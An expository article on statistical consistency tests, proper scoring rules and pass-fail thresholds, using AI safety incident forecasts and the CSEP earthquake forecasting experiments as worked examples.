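# Consistency tests and pass-fail thresholds in safety evaluation

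## What a consistency test is and what it can get wrong

A consistency test is a statistical test of whether a set of observations could plausibly have come from a particular forecast. A forecast is a stated probability distribution for data that nobody has yet seen, such as a probability for 49 incidents next month, another for 50, and so on. The procedure that produces it is a forecasting model. The forecast fails the test when the observations differ from it by more than chance would explain. Seismologists have run such tests on earthquake forecasts since the 1990s, and banks run them on their estimates of trading losses. Developers of AI systems have started to publish forecasts that could be tested the same way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) predicted how often a new system would show each of 20 kinds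 of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with the system's behaviour among real users.

Pass-fail tests are appealing because safety rules often need a yes-or-no answer. Seismology gives a reason for caution, because some informative earthquake forecasts failed consistency tests more often than a forecast that treated every part of the globe as equally dangerous. How much this problem applies to AI depends on what the evaluator is testing.

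### A forecast of 50, a count of 70

Suppose a company forecasts 50 safety incidents on its AI chat service for one month, and its reviewers then count 70. Should the company reject the forecast?

Whether a count is consistent with a forecast depends on the forecast's spread as well as its centre. A common choice for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a forecast of 50 has a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 57 would be unsurprising, but a count of 70 would be nearly three standard deviations above the mean.

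The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, here that the count came from a Poisson distribution with mean 50. The *p-value* is the probability, computed as if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi (2014), in *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts*, describe the version that seismologists apply to earthquake counts, the N-test. It uses two probabilities, one for each tail:

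δ₁ = 1 − F(69 | 50) and δ₂ = F(70 | 50),

where F is the cumulative Poisson distribution. The first is the chance of 70 or more incidents, about 0.004. The second is the chance of 70 or fewer, about 0.997. The forecast fails if either number is below 0.025, which gives the whole test a *significance level* of 5 percent. The tester fixes that level before seeing the data. At 5 percent, a forecast of 50 passes on any count from 37 to 64, so on a count of 70 it fails.

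The p-value of 0.004 is not the probability that the forecast is right. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this confusion and several related ones in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

A small p-value also does not show which assumption failed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation depends on every assumption behind it, not only the null hypothesis. One such assumption is that incidents are independent, but they may come in bunches, for example when a trick for getting round the system's safeguards spreads among users over a weekend. If the mean stays at 50 but the variance is twice as large, as it can be in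 a negative binomial distribution, the chance of 70 or more incidents rises to about 0.033, and the forecast passes on the same count. A pass also proves little, because a count of 70 is consistent with Poisson forecasts of 60, 75 and 85, which cannot all be right.

The test can make two kinds of error. If the true average is 50, the forecast is perfect, but the count will still fall outside the range 37 to 64 in just under 5 percent of months, and the forecast will fail. Failing a forecast or system that meets the standard is a *false rejection*. If the true average is 60, the forecast is too low, but the count will stay inside the range in about 72 percent of months, and the forecast will pass. Passing a forecast or system that does not meet the standard is a *false acceptance*. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Here it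 is about 28 percent if the true average is 60 and about 74 percent if it is 70. Power grows with the amount of data. Over ten months, with 500 incidents forecast and a true average of 600, it is about 99 percent.

Whether that growth is welcome depends on the standard. A *discrepancy* is the gap between what someone predicted, declared or permitted and what happened, and most users of a forecast can accept some discrepancy. The *tolerance* is the largest discrepancy they judge too small to matter, fixed before they see the data. If the company can accept a true average up to 25 percent above the forecast, then an average of 60 meets its standard, and the 99 percent is a rate of false rejection. The American Statistical Association (ASA) warns in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value when the sample is large enough.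 A forecast that is 2 percent too low passes almost as often as a perfect one when it predicts 50 incidents, but fails about 99 times in 100 when it predicts 50,000. Equivalence tests, which are used in drug regulation, avoid this problem by passing a candidate only if the data show that the discrepancy is within the tolerance.

### What makes a forecast good

A consistency test checks whether data fit a single forecast. A *comparison test* uses the same data to determine which of two forecasts did better. The two tests can disagree, as Taroni and colleagues illustrate with basketball. Kevin Durant averaged 28.1 points a game in the 2012–13 season. In one game in November 2012 he scored 18, which was far enough below his average to fail the consistency test, but he wins the comparison test because nobody else on either team scored as many.

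Bank risk management uses both kinds of test, in a fixed order. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) sets out a "validation backtest" of each forecasting model, followed by a "comparative backtest" if neither of two models has failed. That order makes sense only if failing the first test is a good reason to exclude a model from the second, and sometimes it is not. In the incident example, the forecast of 50 could be compared with a flat forecast that gives every count from 0 to 999 a probability of 0.001. On a count of 70, the flat forecast passes, since its smaller tail probability is 0.071, and the forecast of 50 fails. But the forecast of 50 gave exactly 70 incidents a probability of about 0.00136, which is higher than the flat forecast's 0.001.

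The probability a forecast gave to the observed data is its *likelihood*. Statisticians usually take the logarithm, because the log-likelihoods of independent observations add. Here the *log-likelihood* is −6.60 for the forecast of 50 and −6.91 for the flat one, and higher is better. A gap of 0.31 from a single count is weak evidence. A comparison test would collect many such gaps and check whether their average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

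A forecast's likelihood depends on both its calibration and its sharpness. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events with a forecast probability of 10 percent should happen about 10 percent of the time. *Sharpness* is how narrowly the forecast concentrates its probability. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Calibration alone is too weak a goal, as a weather example in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) shows. One forecaster always issues the long-run historical average, while another has an ideal weather model and makes full use of today's conditions. Both are equally well calibrated by the usual check. They differ only in the information they use, which makes the second forecaster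 more useful to someone planning a harvest.

To reward both properties at once, forecasters use a *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, and it is proper if the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. Heinrich, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of point process forecasts*, treat the score S as a penalty and write the condition as

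E_G[S(Y, G)] ≤ E_G[S(Y, F)],

where the outcome Y has the true distribution G and F is any other forecast. The log-likelihood with its sign reversed meets this condition. Williams and colleagues use it to score predicted rates of misbehaviour. If K of N sampled replies show the misbehaviour, a predicted rate p receives the penalty

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

If the true rate is θ, the expected penalty per reply is −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]. Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = θ, so a forecaster who believes the rate is θ minimizes the expected penalty by reporting θ.

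A forecast is "good" here if it is close to the truth, as measured by a proper score, and "poor" if it is far from it, regardless of whether it passes a test. If the true average is again 60 incidents, the expected penalty is 0.94 a month higher for the forecast of 50 than for the true distribution, and 3.44 a month higher for the flat forecast. The forecast of 50 is therefore much better, yet it fails the consistency test in 28 percent of months, while the flat forecast almost never fails.

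This definition is incomplete without a named score, because which forecast is "closer to the truth" can depend on the score. Given enough data, every proper score ranks the true distribution first or tied for first, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. The log-likelihood is the usual choice in the earthquake experiments and the default here.

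### Three questions a safety evaluator may ask

An evaluator may ask whether a forecast of an AI system's behaviour matched what the system then did, whether the system's failure rate is below some limit, or whether the system has changed since an earlier version. These are separate questions, and Williams and colleagues examined all three for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They predicted 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000 and measured 39.0. They tested whether any new kind of misbehaviour occurred at or above a limit of roughly 3 per 100,000. They also checked the direction of change from GPT-5.2, whose measured rate of hateful replies was 17.8 per 100,000. They correctly predicted that this rate would rise but greatly underestimated the increase.

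A consistency test can fail the better forecast, and bad luck is not the only cause. The flat forecast passes because almost no count could contradict it, so a forecaster who wanted only to pass would have reason to imitate it.

A limit on the failure rate works much better. Suppose the limit is an average of 50 incidents a month, and a system fails the test if it has 63 or more in a month. A system that averages exactly 50 then fails in about 4 percent of months, and one that averages 70 fails in about 81 percent. As long as evaluators test both systems equally hard and count accurately, the system with the lower true rate always has the lower chance of failing, though it can still fail by chance.

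Testing against a limit raises a different difficulty, the *burden of proof*, which determines whether the system passes or fails when the data are too few to decide. Under the rule just described, the evaluator presumes that the system is within the limit and fails it only on strong evidence that it is over. The evaluator could instead presume that the system is over the limit and pass it only on strong evidence that it is within. At the same 5 percent level, the system would then need 38 incidents or fewer to pass, so every count from 39 to 62 passes under the first presumption and fails under the second. The meaning of a "type I error", the rejection of a true null hypothesis, also depends on this choice. It is a false rejection of the system if the null hypothesis is "within the limit" and a false acceptance if the null hypothesis is "over the limit".

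A test for change can penalise improvement. Suppose the earlier version averaged 50 incidents a month and the new one has 30. The two-sided test from the first example detects a difference, because 30 is below its lower limit of 37. If any difference blocks release, the new version is held back because it is safer. A one-sided test that detects only increases avoids this problem. The two-sided test is still useful because a change in either direction may mean that old evaluation results no longer apply.

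### From a test result to a decision

A p-value of 0.004 does not by itself determine whether the company should withdraw the forecast or delay the next release. If the company had judged that anything under 200 incidents a month was acceptable, a count of 70 would discredit its forecast, but the AI system would still be within that limit.

Neyman and Pearson, who gave hypothesis testing its modern form, doubted in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They thought a test could instead supply a rule of behaviour that would keep errors rare over many cases. They compared rejecting a true hypothesis to convicting an innocent man, and accepting a false one to acquitting a guilty man. Which error is worse depends on whether the punishment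 is death or a fine, and on the danger that released criminals pose. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them. Their contemporary Ronald Fisher instead treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence in the case at hand. Lytsy and colleagues attribute much of today's confusion to mixing the two views.

Wasserstein and Lazar advise against basing a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, though they grant that practical decisions often require a yes or no. Some statisticians want to go further and drop the 0.05 convention altogether. A task force that the ASA president set up in 2019 disagreed, and defended significance tests as important tools when properly applied and interpreted.

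A test result becomes a *pass-fail threshold* when someone commits in advance to act on it, for example by holding back the next version if the monthly incident count reaches 65. Errors in either direction then have consequences. Suppose an average of 50 incidents a month is acceptable and an average of 70 is not. A trigger at 65 holds back an acceptable system in about 2 percent of months and lets an unacceptable one through in about 26 percent. With a trigger at 60, those figures are about 9 and 10 percent. Choosing between the two triggers means weighing the harm from a delay against the harm from 20 extra incidents a month, and the conventional 5 percent level is set without regard to either.

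Earthquake forecasters have had a similar argument. The researchers who planned an early regional experiment proposed that any forecasting model that failed a consistency test should be "rejected". Taroni and colleagues concluded that the tests should be used to diagnose whether a model gets the number, locations or sizes of earthquakes wrong, and not to reject models.

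## Real forecasting experiments with earthquakes

The proposal to reject any forecasting model that failed a test came from California. In 2000, seismologists formed the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group to improve estimates of seismic hazard there. Some extrapolated from past earthquakes, while others relied on slip rates along faults or on measurements of how the ground is deforming. To find out which approach worked, they agreed to register forecasts for the five years from January 2006. The experiment included 19 forecasts, according to Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*.

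The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international partnership, took over the experiment when RELM ended. It has since started others in Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the western Pacific, and one covering the whole globe. Its main rule is that modellers must submit a forecast, or the software that generates it, before the forecast period begins. CSEP's testing centres time-stamp each submission and keep all the data so that anyone can repeat a test. Modellers who find a mistake can submit a correction, but the corrected forecast is tested only on later earthquakes, as happened when one RELM team submitted a correction in November 2006.

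### The number, likelihood and space tests

CSEP divides a region into cells, and a forecasting model gives each cell j an expected number of earthquakes, λⱼ. In the original format, participants treat the count in each cell as Poisson and independent of the counts elsewhere. If ωⱼ earthquakes then occur in cell j, the log-likelihood of the whole forecast is

L = Σⱼ [−λⱼ + ωⱼ ln λⱼ − ln(ωⱼ!)].

A cell with an expected number of 0.01 earthquakes contributes −0.01 if none occur, −4.6 if one occurs and −9.9 if two occur.

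CSEP's consistency tests follow *Likelihood-based Tests for Evaluating Space-Rate-Magnitude Earthquake Forecasts* (Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades, 2010). The *number test*, or N-test, is the calculation applied earlier to the 70 incidents. The tester compares the forecast total, N_fore, which is the sum of the λⱼ, with the observed total, N_obs.

The *likelihood test*, or L-test, covers the whole forecast at once. The tester first computes L for the real earthquakes. A computer then generates thousands of artificial earthquake catalogues, drawing the count in each cell as if the forecast were true, and computes the log-likelihood Lₓ of each one. The test result is the share of artificial catalogues that score no better than the real one:

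γ = #{Lₓ ≤ L} / #{Lₓ}.

The forecast fails if γ is below 0.05. It does not fail if γ is close to 1, and this way of testing has been mathematically proven to favour forecasts that are too evenly spread. The result also depends on the total number of earthquakes, because each extra one usually lowers L. A forecast of too few earthquakes therefore tends to fail the L-test as well as the N-test.

The *space test*, or S-test, checks only how well a forecast predicts where earthquakes occur. The tester multiplies every λⱼ by N_obs / N_fore to make the forecast total equal the observed total, then repeats the steps of the L-test using only locations. CSEP also has a test for magnitudes and a "conditional" likelihood test, which gives every artificial catalogue the same number of earthquakes as the real one.

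Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2007), in *Earthquake likelihood model testing*, wanted consistency tests to help decide which models to use to estimate seismic hazard. Taroni and colleagues attribute to them the rule that a model is rejected if it fails a single test. This rule is stricter than the 5 percent significance level of each test suggests. A perfect forecast would fail at least one of three independent tests about 14 percent of the time, and at least one of twelve about 46 percent of the time. The actual rates are somewhat lower because the tests overlap.

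### The global experiment of 2009 to 2012

The evidence against the rule comes mainly from CSEP's first global experiment, which Taroni and colleagues assessed after four years. At the start of each year, forecasting models gave an expected number of earthquakes for each of the 64,800 one-degree cells covering the Earth. The targets were earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more at depths of 30 km or less. There were 92, 103, 108 and 91 in the four years.

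The experiment included three real models. The double branching model (DBM) represents two kinds of clustering, ordinary aftershocks and a slower rise and fall in activity. The Kagan and Jackson smoothed seismicity model (KJSS), which was added a year late, spreads each past earthquake over the surrounding area in a direction that depends on the presumed fault. TripleS also smooths past earthquakes, using a simple bell-shaped curve with one adjustable parameter.

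After the experiment ended, the researchers added three reference forecasts. The uniform forecast gave every part of the globe the same earthquake rate per unit of area. The "perfect" forecast gave each cell exactly the number of earthquakes that had occurred there, and the "semi-perfect" forecast gave each cell half that number. The researchers also tried several weighted averages of the real models. The average with the best log-likelihood used weights from a betting game described below.

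| Forecast | Consistency tests failed | Mean yearly log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| DBM | 3 of 12 | −540 |
| KJSS | 3 of 9 | −494 |
| TripleS | 9 of 12 | −1,353 |
| Best weighted average | 3 of 12 | −463 |
| Uniform | 5 of 12 | −755 |
| Semi-perfect | 8 of 12 | −109 |

The original rule would have rejected every forecast in the table. TripleS failed nine tests, while the uniform forecast failed only five. The semi-perfect forecast never passed the N-test or the L-test, although its log-likelihood was by far the best in the table. The researchers inferred that consistency tests can reject good models more often than bad ones, so they wanted to keep the tests for diagnosis only.

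The semi-perfect forecast is weak support for that inference. Its makers designed it to fail the N-test by setting its total at 46 earthquakes for a year that had 92, and they could build it only because they already knew where every earthquake had happened. It proves that a forecast can score very well and still fail, but it doesn't show how often real forecasts do so. It also passed the S-test every year, so the tests correctly identified that its error was in the number of earthquakes and not in their locations.

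The other real models, DBM and KJSS, both had better log-likelihoods than the uniform forecast and failed a smaller share of their tests, as did the best weighted average. The claim that a real and informative model fared worse than the uniform forecast therefore rests on TripleS alone. Even if the twelve tests were independent, two forecasts with the same chance of failing would differ by as much as nine failures to five about one time in five.

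TripleS also had an unusual defect, a shortcut in its code that left many cells with an expected number of exactly zero earthquakes. Earthquakes struck such cells in 2009, 2010 and 2012. When that happens, the forecast's log-likelihood is minus infinity, so TripleS officially failed every likelihood-based test in those years. To learn more about the model, the researchers replaced each zero with 10⁻³⁰⁰. An earthquake in such a cell still lowers the log-likelihood by about 691 points.

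This penalty makes up more than half of TripleS's total score in both 2009 and 2012. The model scored −1,160 in 2009 and −1,119 in 2012, so only one earthquake in each year can have fallen in a zero cell. If the replacement value had been one in a million, that earthquake would have lowered the score by about 14 points. TripleS would have scored about −483 in 2009 and −442 in 2012, better than every other real model in both years.

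Six of TripleS's nine failures were in the L-test and S-test in the three years with a zero-cell earthquake. The zeros could not have affected the other six tests, which were the N-test in all four years and the L-test and S-test in 2011. TripleS failed three of these six and the uniform forecast failed two, a much smaller gap than the overall nine to five.

In 2011, when no earthquake hit a zero cell, TripleS had the best log-likelihood of the three real models, at −483. It still failed the N-test and the L-test that year, while the uniform forecast failed one test. TripleS probably failed both because it forecast too few earthquakes in total. It failed the N-test only in the two years with the most earthquakes, and a low total also makes a forecast more likely to fail the L-test. It passed the S-test, so its map was consistent with the data.

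The uniform forecast was uninformative only about location. It used the previous year's count as its total, a reasonable guess, and passed the N-test in three years out of four. It failed the S-test every year, as it should have. The anomaly is that it passed the L-test every year, while TripleS failed that test every year.

### Two scores, two rankings

Whether TripleS was a good model at all depends on the score. By log-likelihood it was worse than the uniform forecast over the whole period. By the *parimutuel gambling score* it was the best of the three real models in every year. In this game each model stakes one credit on every cell, dividing it among the possible outcomes according to its forecast. The models then share the pot in proportion to the probability that each gave to what actually happened. With n models, a model that gave the outcome probability p₁ wins

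R = −1 + n p₁ / (p₁ + … + pₙ).

A model can lose at most one credit per cell, so the earthquakes that greatly lowered TripleS's log-likelihood reduced its score very little here. The researchers describe the choice as between a forecast that never misses badly and one that is very good for most earthquakes.

The gambling score is not proper, because a forecaster can sometimes raise its expected score by misstating the probability, although Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018) call it proper in their assessment of CSEP's Italian experiments. Suppose the true probability of an earthquake in a cell is 10 percent and the only rival forecasts 1 percent. A forecast of 10 percent wins 0.039 credits on average, while a forecast of 5.5 percent wins 0.048. A score that rewards understating the risk is poor evidence that TripleS was the best model. The log-likelihood is proper, but in this experiment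 it mostly measured the effect of one programming decision.

### California, 2011 to 2020

*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 forecasts against the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more that struck the California testing region in ten years. Six of the forecasts came from the original RELM experiment. The other sixteen were hybrids, which multiplied the winner of that experiment, HKJ, by a function of one or two of its rivals. HKJ is made by smoothing the locations of past earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more.

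HKJ failed the number, space and conditional likelihood tests, even though none of the other forecasts was significantly more informative. EBEL-C, a much cruder model that averages the past rate of larger earthquakes over wide blocks, passed the conditional likelihood test. On average, each earthquake was about 19 times less probable under EBEL-C than under HKJ. Neither objection to the global experiment applies here, because nobody designed HKJ to fail and no earthquake hit a cell that it had forecast to be safe.

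Some test results did agree with how informative the models were. A model that looks for areas of strongly fluctuating activity failed the space and conditional likelihood tests, and it was even less informative than EBEL-C. Two models for southern California passed the conditional likelihood test, and the data could not show whether they were more or less informative than HKJ.

All 22 forecasts failed the Poisson N-test because the decade was quiet, with 40 target earthquakes compared with 83 in the 1990s. The Poisson assumption understates how much counts vary from decade to decade. Past counts per decade have a standard deviation of about 18, but a Poisson forecast of 50 earthquakes has a standard deviation of only about 7. When the researchers used a negative binomial distribution with the historical variance, a few of the forecasts passed.

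The other cause is clustering. In December 2016 three earthquakes struck a single cell near Hawthorne, Nevada, on the same day. The Poisson formula treats them as independent events, which lowered HKJ's log-likelihood by about 20 points. Bayona and colleagues also tried a binary version, which records only whether a cell had any earthquakes, and the drop shrank to about 6 points. HKJ still failed the S-test, because many of the earthquakes happened where its forecast rates were low. This was a real fault in HKJ's map, but no other forecast in the experiment had a significantly better map.

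### Italy, 2009 to 2014

The Italian experiments give more support to consistency tests, because forecasts that passed usually did better than those that failed. The experiments included 19 forecasts for a single five-year period. Taroni and colleagues judged them at the 1 percent level instead of 5 percent, to allow for how strict the Poisson assumption makes the tests. Seven of the 19 passed the number, space and magnitude tests, if a borderline result counts as a pass. Those seven ranked 1st, 3rd, 5th, 6th, 8th, 9th and 12th by log-likelihood per earthquake. The seven lowest-ranked forecasts all failed at least one test.

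A strict rule would still have made serious mistakes. It would have rejected the second-ranked forecast, Italy's official seismic hazard model corrected to include aftershocks, for failing the S-test, and kept the forecast ranked 12th. There were only 14 target earthquakes. Ten were connected with one sequence in the Emilia region in 2012, and five fell in the same cell, so different forecasts could have failed in another five-year period.

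Another of the Italian experiments, with forecasts updated every day, shows how to diagnose a model's errors. A model called ETES predicted 342 times as many earthquakes as occurred, and its authors traced the error to a software bug. Two versions of another model, STEP, passed the N-test and failed the S-test, mostly on very active days. Maps of the forecasts showed that they failed because they placed aftershocks too close to the main earthquake. The one model that passed all three tests, a version of the "epidemic-type" aftershock model, also ranked first on every score.

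### From rejection to diagnosis

By 2022 CSEP no longer applied the original rule. Bayona and colleagues write that CSEP does "not formally 'reject'" a model for failing a test at the 5 percent level. CSEP researchers report the p-values and treat a low one as a sign of a discrepancy that may be worth investigating.

The tests are also limited as diagnostic tools. According to *Residual Analysis for Earthquake Forecast Models* (2012), the N-test and L-test often miss a poor fit unless the overall rate is badly wrong. When they do detect a problem, they usually do not show where or when the model went wrong. In the STEP case, the S-test narrowed the search to the map, but the researchers found the fault by looking at the maps.

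Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models*, object to the tests on more basic grounds. Some forecasting models provide only an expected number of earthquakes for each cell. The tester then assumes a Poisson distribution around that number and tests both together, so a model can fail even when its expected numbers are correct. A model can also pass despite being worse than competitors that fail. They think the tests can mislead unless the forecaster intended a Poisson distribution. CSEP has added versions that avoid this assumption by comparing the data with catalogues simulated by the forecasting model itself.

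They propose a more direct check of calibration. Take all the cells and days for which a model expected 0.7 earthquakes, for example, and see whether the observed average was close to 0.7. Doing this over the whole range of forecasts gives a curve that shows where the model expects too many or too few. The average score then splits into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

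where lower scores are better. Miscalibration is the improvement available from correcting the forecast values while keeping their order. Discrimination is the advantage of the corrected forecast over one that always gives the long-run average, and uncertainty depends only on the data. If someone multiplies a model's forecasts by four, miscalibration rises and discrimination stays the same. The semi-perfect forecast would show the same pattern, with excellent discrimination and a miscalibration that doubling every number would remove. A pass-fail result hides that difference.

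### What comparison tests add

CSEP's usual measure for comparing two forecasts is the information gain of model A over model B for earthquake i,

IGᵢ = ln λ_A,i − ln λ_B,i − (Λ_A − Λ_B)/N,

where λ_A,i is the number A expected in the cell where the earthquake happened, Λ_A is A's total for the region, and N is the number of earthquakes. The last term stops a model from winning simply by forecasting more earthquakes everywhere.

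On the earthquakes used to build them, from 2006 to 2010, three of the California hybrids had gains of roughly 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 per earthquake over HKJ. On the next ten years of earthquakes, they had losses of 0.42, 0.71 and 0.68 per earthquake relative to HKJ. HKJ and all three hybrids failed the conditional likelihood test, so its pass-fail results could not have shown that the extra complexity had made the forecasts worse.

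RELM's original comparison test, the R-test, checked whether the log-likelihood ratio of models A and B was surprisingly low if A was true. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* that this is really a consistency test of A, so it could find A worse than B and also B worse than A. They also prove that the Poisson log-likelihood is a valid way to compare expected numbers even if earthquakes do not follow a Poisson distribution. Comparison tests can therefore drop the Poisson assumption, which causes many failures in the older consistency tests.

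The replacement for the R-test, CSEP's T-test, has a smaller flaw. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues found that it estimates the variance of the score differences incorrectly, which makes its p-values unreliable. They recommend the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists developed to compare forecasts and which allows for scores that are correlated from one day to the next. To check this test, they created two artificial models that were equally good. Each day, one used the forecast of a randomly chosen real model and the other used the forecast of a second real model. Over 400 repetitions, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no difference between the models. Bayona and colleagues used the T-test, so their statements about which differences between the California forecasts were significant are less reliable. The flaw does not affect their ranking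 of the forecasts.

The researchers also applied the new methods to five models that made weekly forecasts for Italy between 2005 and 2020, and found that the ranking depended on the score. A weighted average of three models came first on the Poisson score, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed and constant terms removed, but a single model came first on the squared error. Both scores reward an honest report of the expected number of earthquakes. The squared error treats all levels of risk alike, while the Poisson score puts most weight on small expected numbers. The researchers prefer the Poisson score because decisions about earthquake precautions nearly always involve small probabilities.

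In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer regard CSEP as a gold standard for testing forecasts but think it has led to only very small improvements in forecasting. They argue that learning that model A beat model B does not help researchers improve either one, and that A may not win over the next five years. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer also blame very fine global grids, because a test has little power when only a handful of earthquakes fall among millions of cells.

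Their most practical complaint is that the log-likelihood rewards a model equally for forecasting a magnitude 3 earthquake and a magnitude 7. They suggest adding a measure for the largest 5 percent of earthquakes, which divides a model's average forecast rate at the times and places of those earthquakes by its overall average rate. A uniform forecast would score about 1. The popular epidemic-type models do well in many CSEP comparisons, but the two authors think most versions are barely better than a uniform rate at forecasting the largest earthquakes.

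## Why sharp forecasts fail and vague ones pass

In the global earthquake experiment, the uniform forecast passed the likelihood test every year and TripleS failed it every year. A coding shortcut explains some of TripleS's failures, but consistency tests can favour vague forecasts even when the code is correct. With enough data, a test will detect errors in a sharp forecast even if they are too small to matter. A forecast with a very wide spread is hard to contradict, however much data there is, if the tester checks only its centre. The likelihood test adds a further bias because its statistic tends to be higher for vaguer forecasts.

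### With enough data, almost every forecast fails

Suppose a forecast gives a quantity a mean of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ, but the true mean is μ₀ + γ. The tester averages n observations to get x̄ and computes

T = √n (x̄ − μ₀) / σ.

If the forecast is right, T has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the forecast when T falls outside ±1.96. *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) shows that if the forecast is wrong, the mean of T shifts to √n γ/σ and its standard deviation stays the same. The shift grows with the square root of n while the limits stay fixed, so any nonzero error will push T outside them for large enough n.

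The test has 80 percent power when the shift reaches 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, because a standard normal variable falls below 0.84 about 80 percent of the time. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 (σ/γ)².

An error of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 196 observations to detect, one of 0.02 takes about 19,600, and one of 0.002 takes about two million. Poisson counts follow nearly the same rule. If the true average is higher than the forecast by a fraction r, the tester needs about 7.85/r² expected events. With roughly 100 target earthquakes a year, the global experiment could reliably detect an error of about 28 percent in a yearly total, or about 14 percent in the four-year total.

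The *expected log-score loss* of a forecast is how far its expected log-likelihood falls below the true distribution's. For an error in the mean, it is γ²/2σ² per observation. Multiplying this by the n above gives a total loss of about 3.9 for an error of any size. The test therefore reaches 80 percent power at the same total loss, whether that loss accumulates over 200 observations or two million, but a user of the forecast usually cares about the loss per observation.

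Statisticians often trace this objection to Joseph Berkson's *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938). The chi-square test compares the counts in several categories with the counts a forecast expected. If the forecast proportions are slightly wrong, the expected excess in the test statistic grows in proportion to the sample size. The same problem affects clinical risk models when researchers test them on very large groups of patients. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* recommends that researchers with big datasets ask "is it worth finding?" instead of "can we find it?"

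Marzocchi, Zechar and Jordan (2012) argue in *Bayesian Forecast Evaluation and Ensemble Earthquake Forecasting* that choosing an earthquake model for practical use takes more than checking its consistency with data. They propose adding Bayes factors, which measure the relative skill of forecasts. For two fixed forecasts, the Bayes factor is the probability one gave to the data divided by the probability the other gave. As more data come in, this ratio moves further in favour of the better forecast.

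*To P or not to P* (2013) argues that large samples are not a problem, because they reliably lead to rejection only if the null hypothesis is wrong, and rejecting a wrong hypothesis is what a test is for. The paper instead objects to reporting a p-value without the size of the effect, which it says should be rare. This is a good defence of p-values in research articles, but a weaker one of pass-fail rules, where the verdict often decides what happens next and the size of the discrepancy may play no part.

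The sample size also changes what a rejection means. In the Benford paper's example, the test statistic has the same value for samples of 100 and 1,000. With 100 observations, that value is good evidence that the discrepancy is larger than 0.144, but with 1,000 it is equally good evidence only that the discrepancy is larger than 0.045. Two forecasts that fail with the same p-value can therefore have errors of very different sizes.

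One response is to raise the limit for rejection as data accumulate. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published such a test in 1938, according to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. The usual 5 percent test rejects when T² exceeds 3.84. In one of Jeffreys's two cases, the limit was about the same at 200 observations but rose to about 6.64 at 4,000. This only delays rejection, because a fixed error makes T² grow in proportion to the number of observations, while the limit grows with the logarithm of that number. An error of 0.02 standard deviations has an even chance of failing the usual test at about 9,600 observations and Jeffreys's at about 21,000.

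*Significance and Replication in simple counting experiments* (2020) proposes changing the null hypothesis from a single value to a distribution of values. In the incident example, the company might say that the underlying monthly average varies by about 10 percent from month to month. If it does, a forecast that is 2 percent too low fails in only about 5.5 percent of months, even if there are millions of incidents. Detecting the error would take about 200 months. Deciding how much variation to allow is difficult, because a forecaster who overstates it also becomes hard to reject.

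### A wide forecast is hard to contradict

Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Forecast A has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Forecast B has the correct mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 3. A tester collects 400 observations and tests each forecast's mean at the 5 percent level.

If A were right, the average of 400 observations would have a standard deviation of 0.05, and A passes if the average falls between 0.102 and 0.298. The actual average is close to 0, so A fails about 98 percent of the time. If B were right, the standard deviation would be 0.15, and B passes if the average falls between −0.294 and 0.294. The average would have to be almost six of its actual standard deviations from 0 to fall outside that range, so B almost never fails.

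The log score ranks them the other way round. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected loss per observation in this example is

ln s + (1 + m²)/(2s²) − ½.

This is 0.02 for A and 0.65 for B. On a geometric average, A assigns the outcomes 98 percent of their true probability density, and B assigns them 52 percent.

A's forecaster could improve the chance of passing the test by making the forecast worse. Keeping the mean at 0.2 and raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 would cut the chance of failing from 98 percent to 3 percent, but it would raise the expected loss from 0.02 to 0.66.

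B passes because the tester checked only the mean. The tester could also check the spread using the root mean square, which is the typical distance of the observations from the forecast mean. If B were right, this distance would usually be between 2.79 and 3.21 for 400 observations. It is actually about 1, so B is practically certain to fail this test. Even with five observations, the test would reject B about 80 percent of the time.

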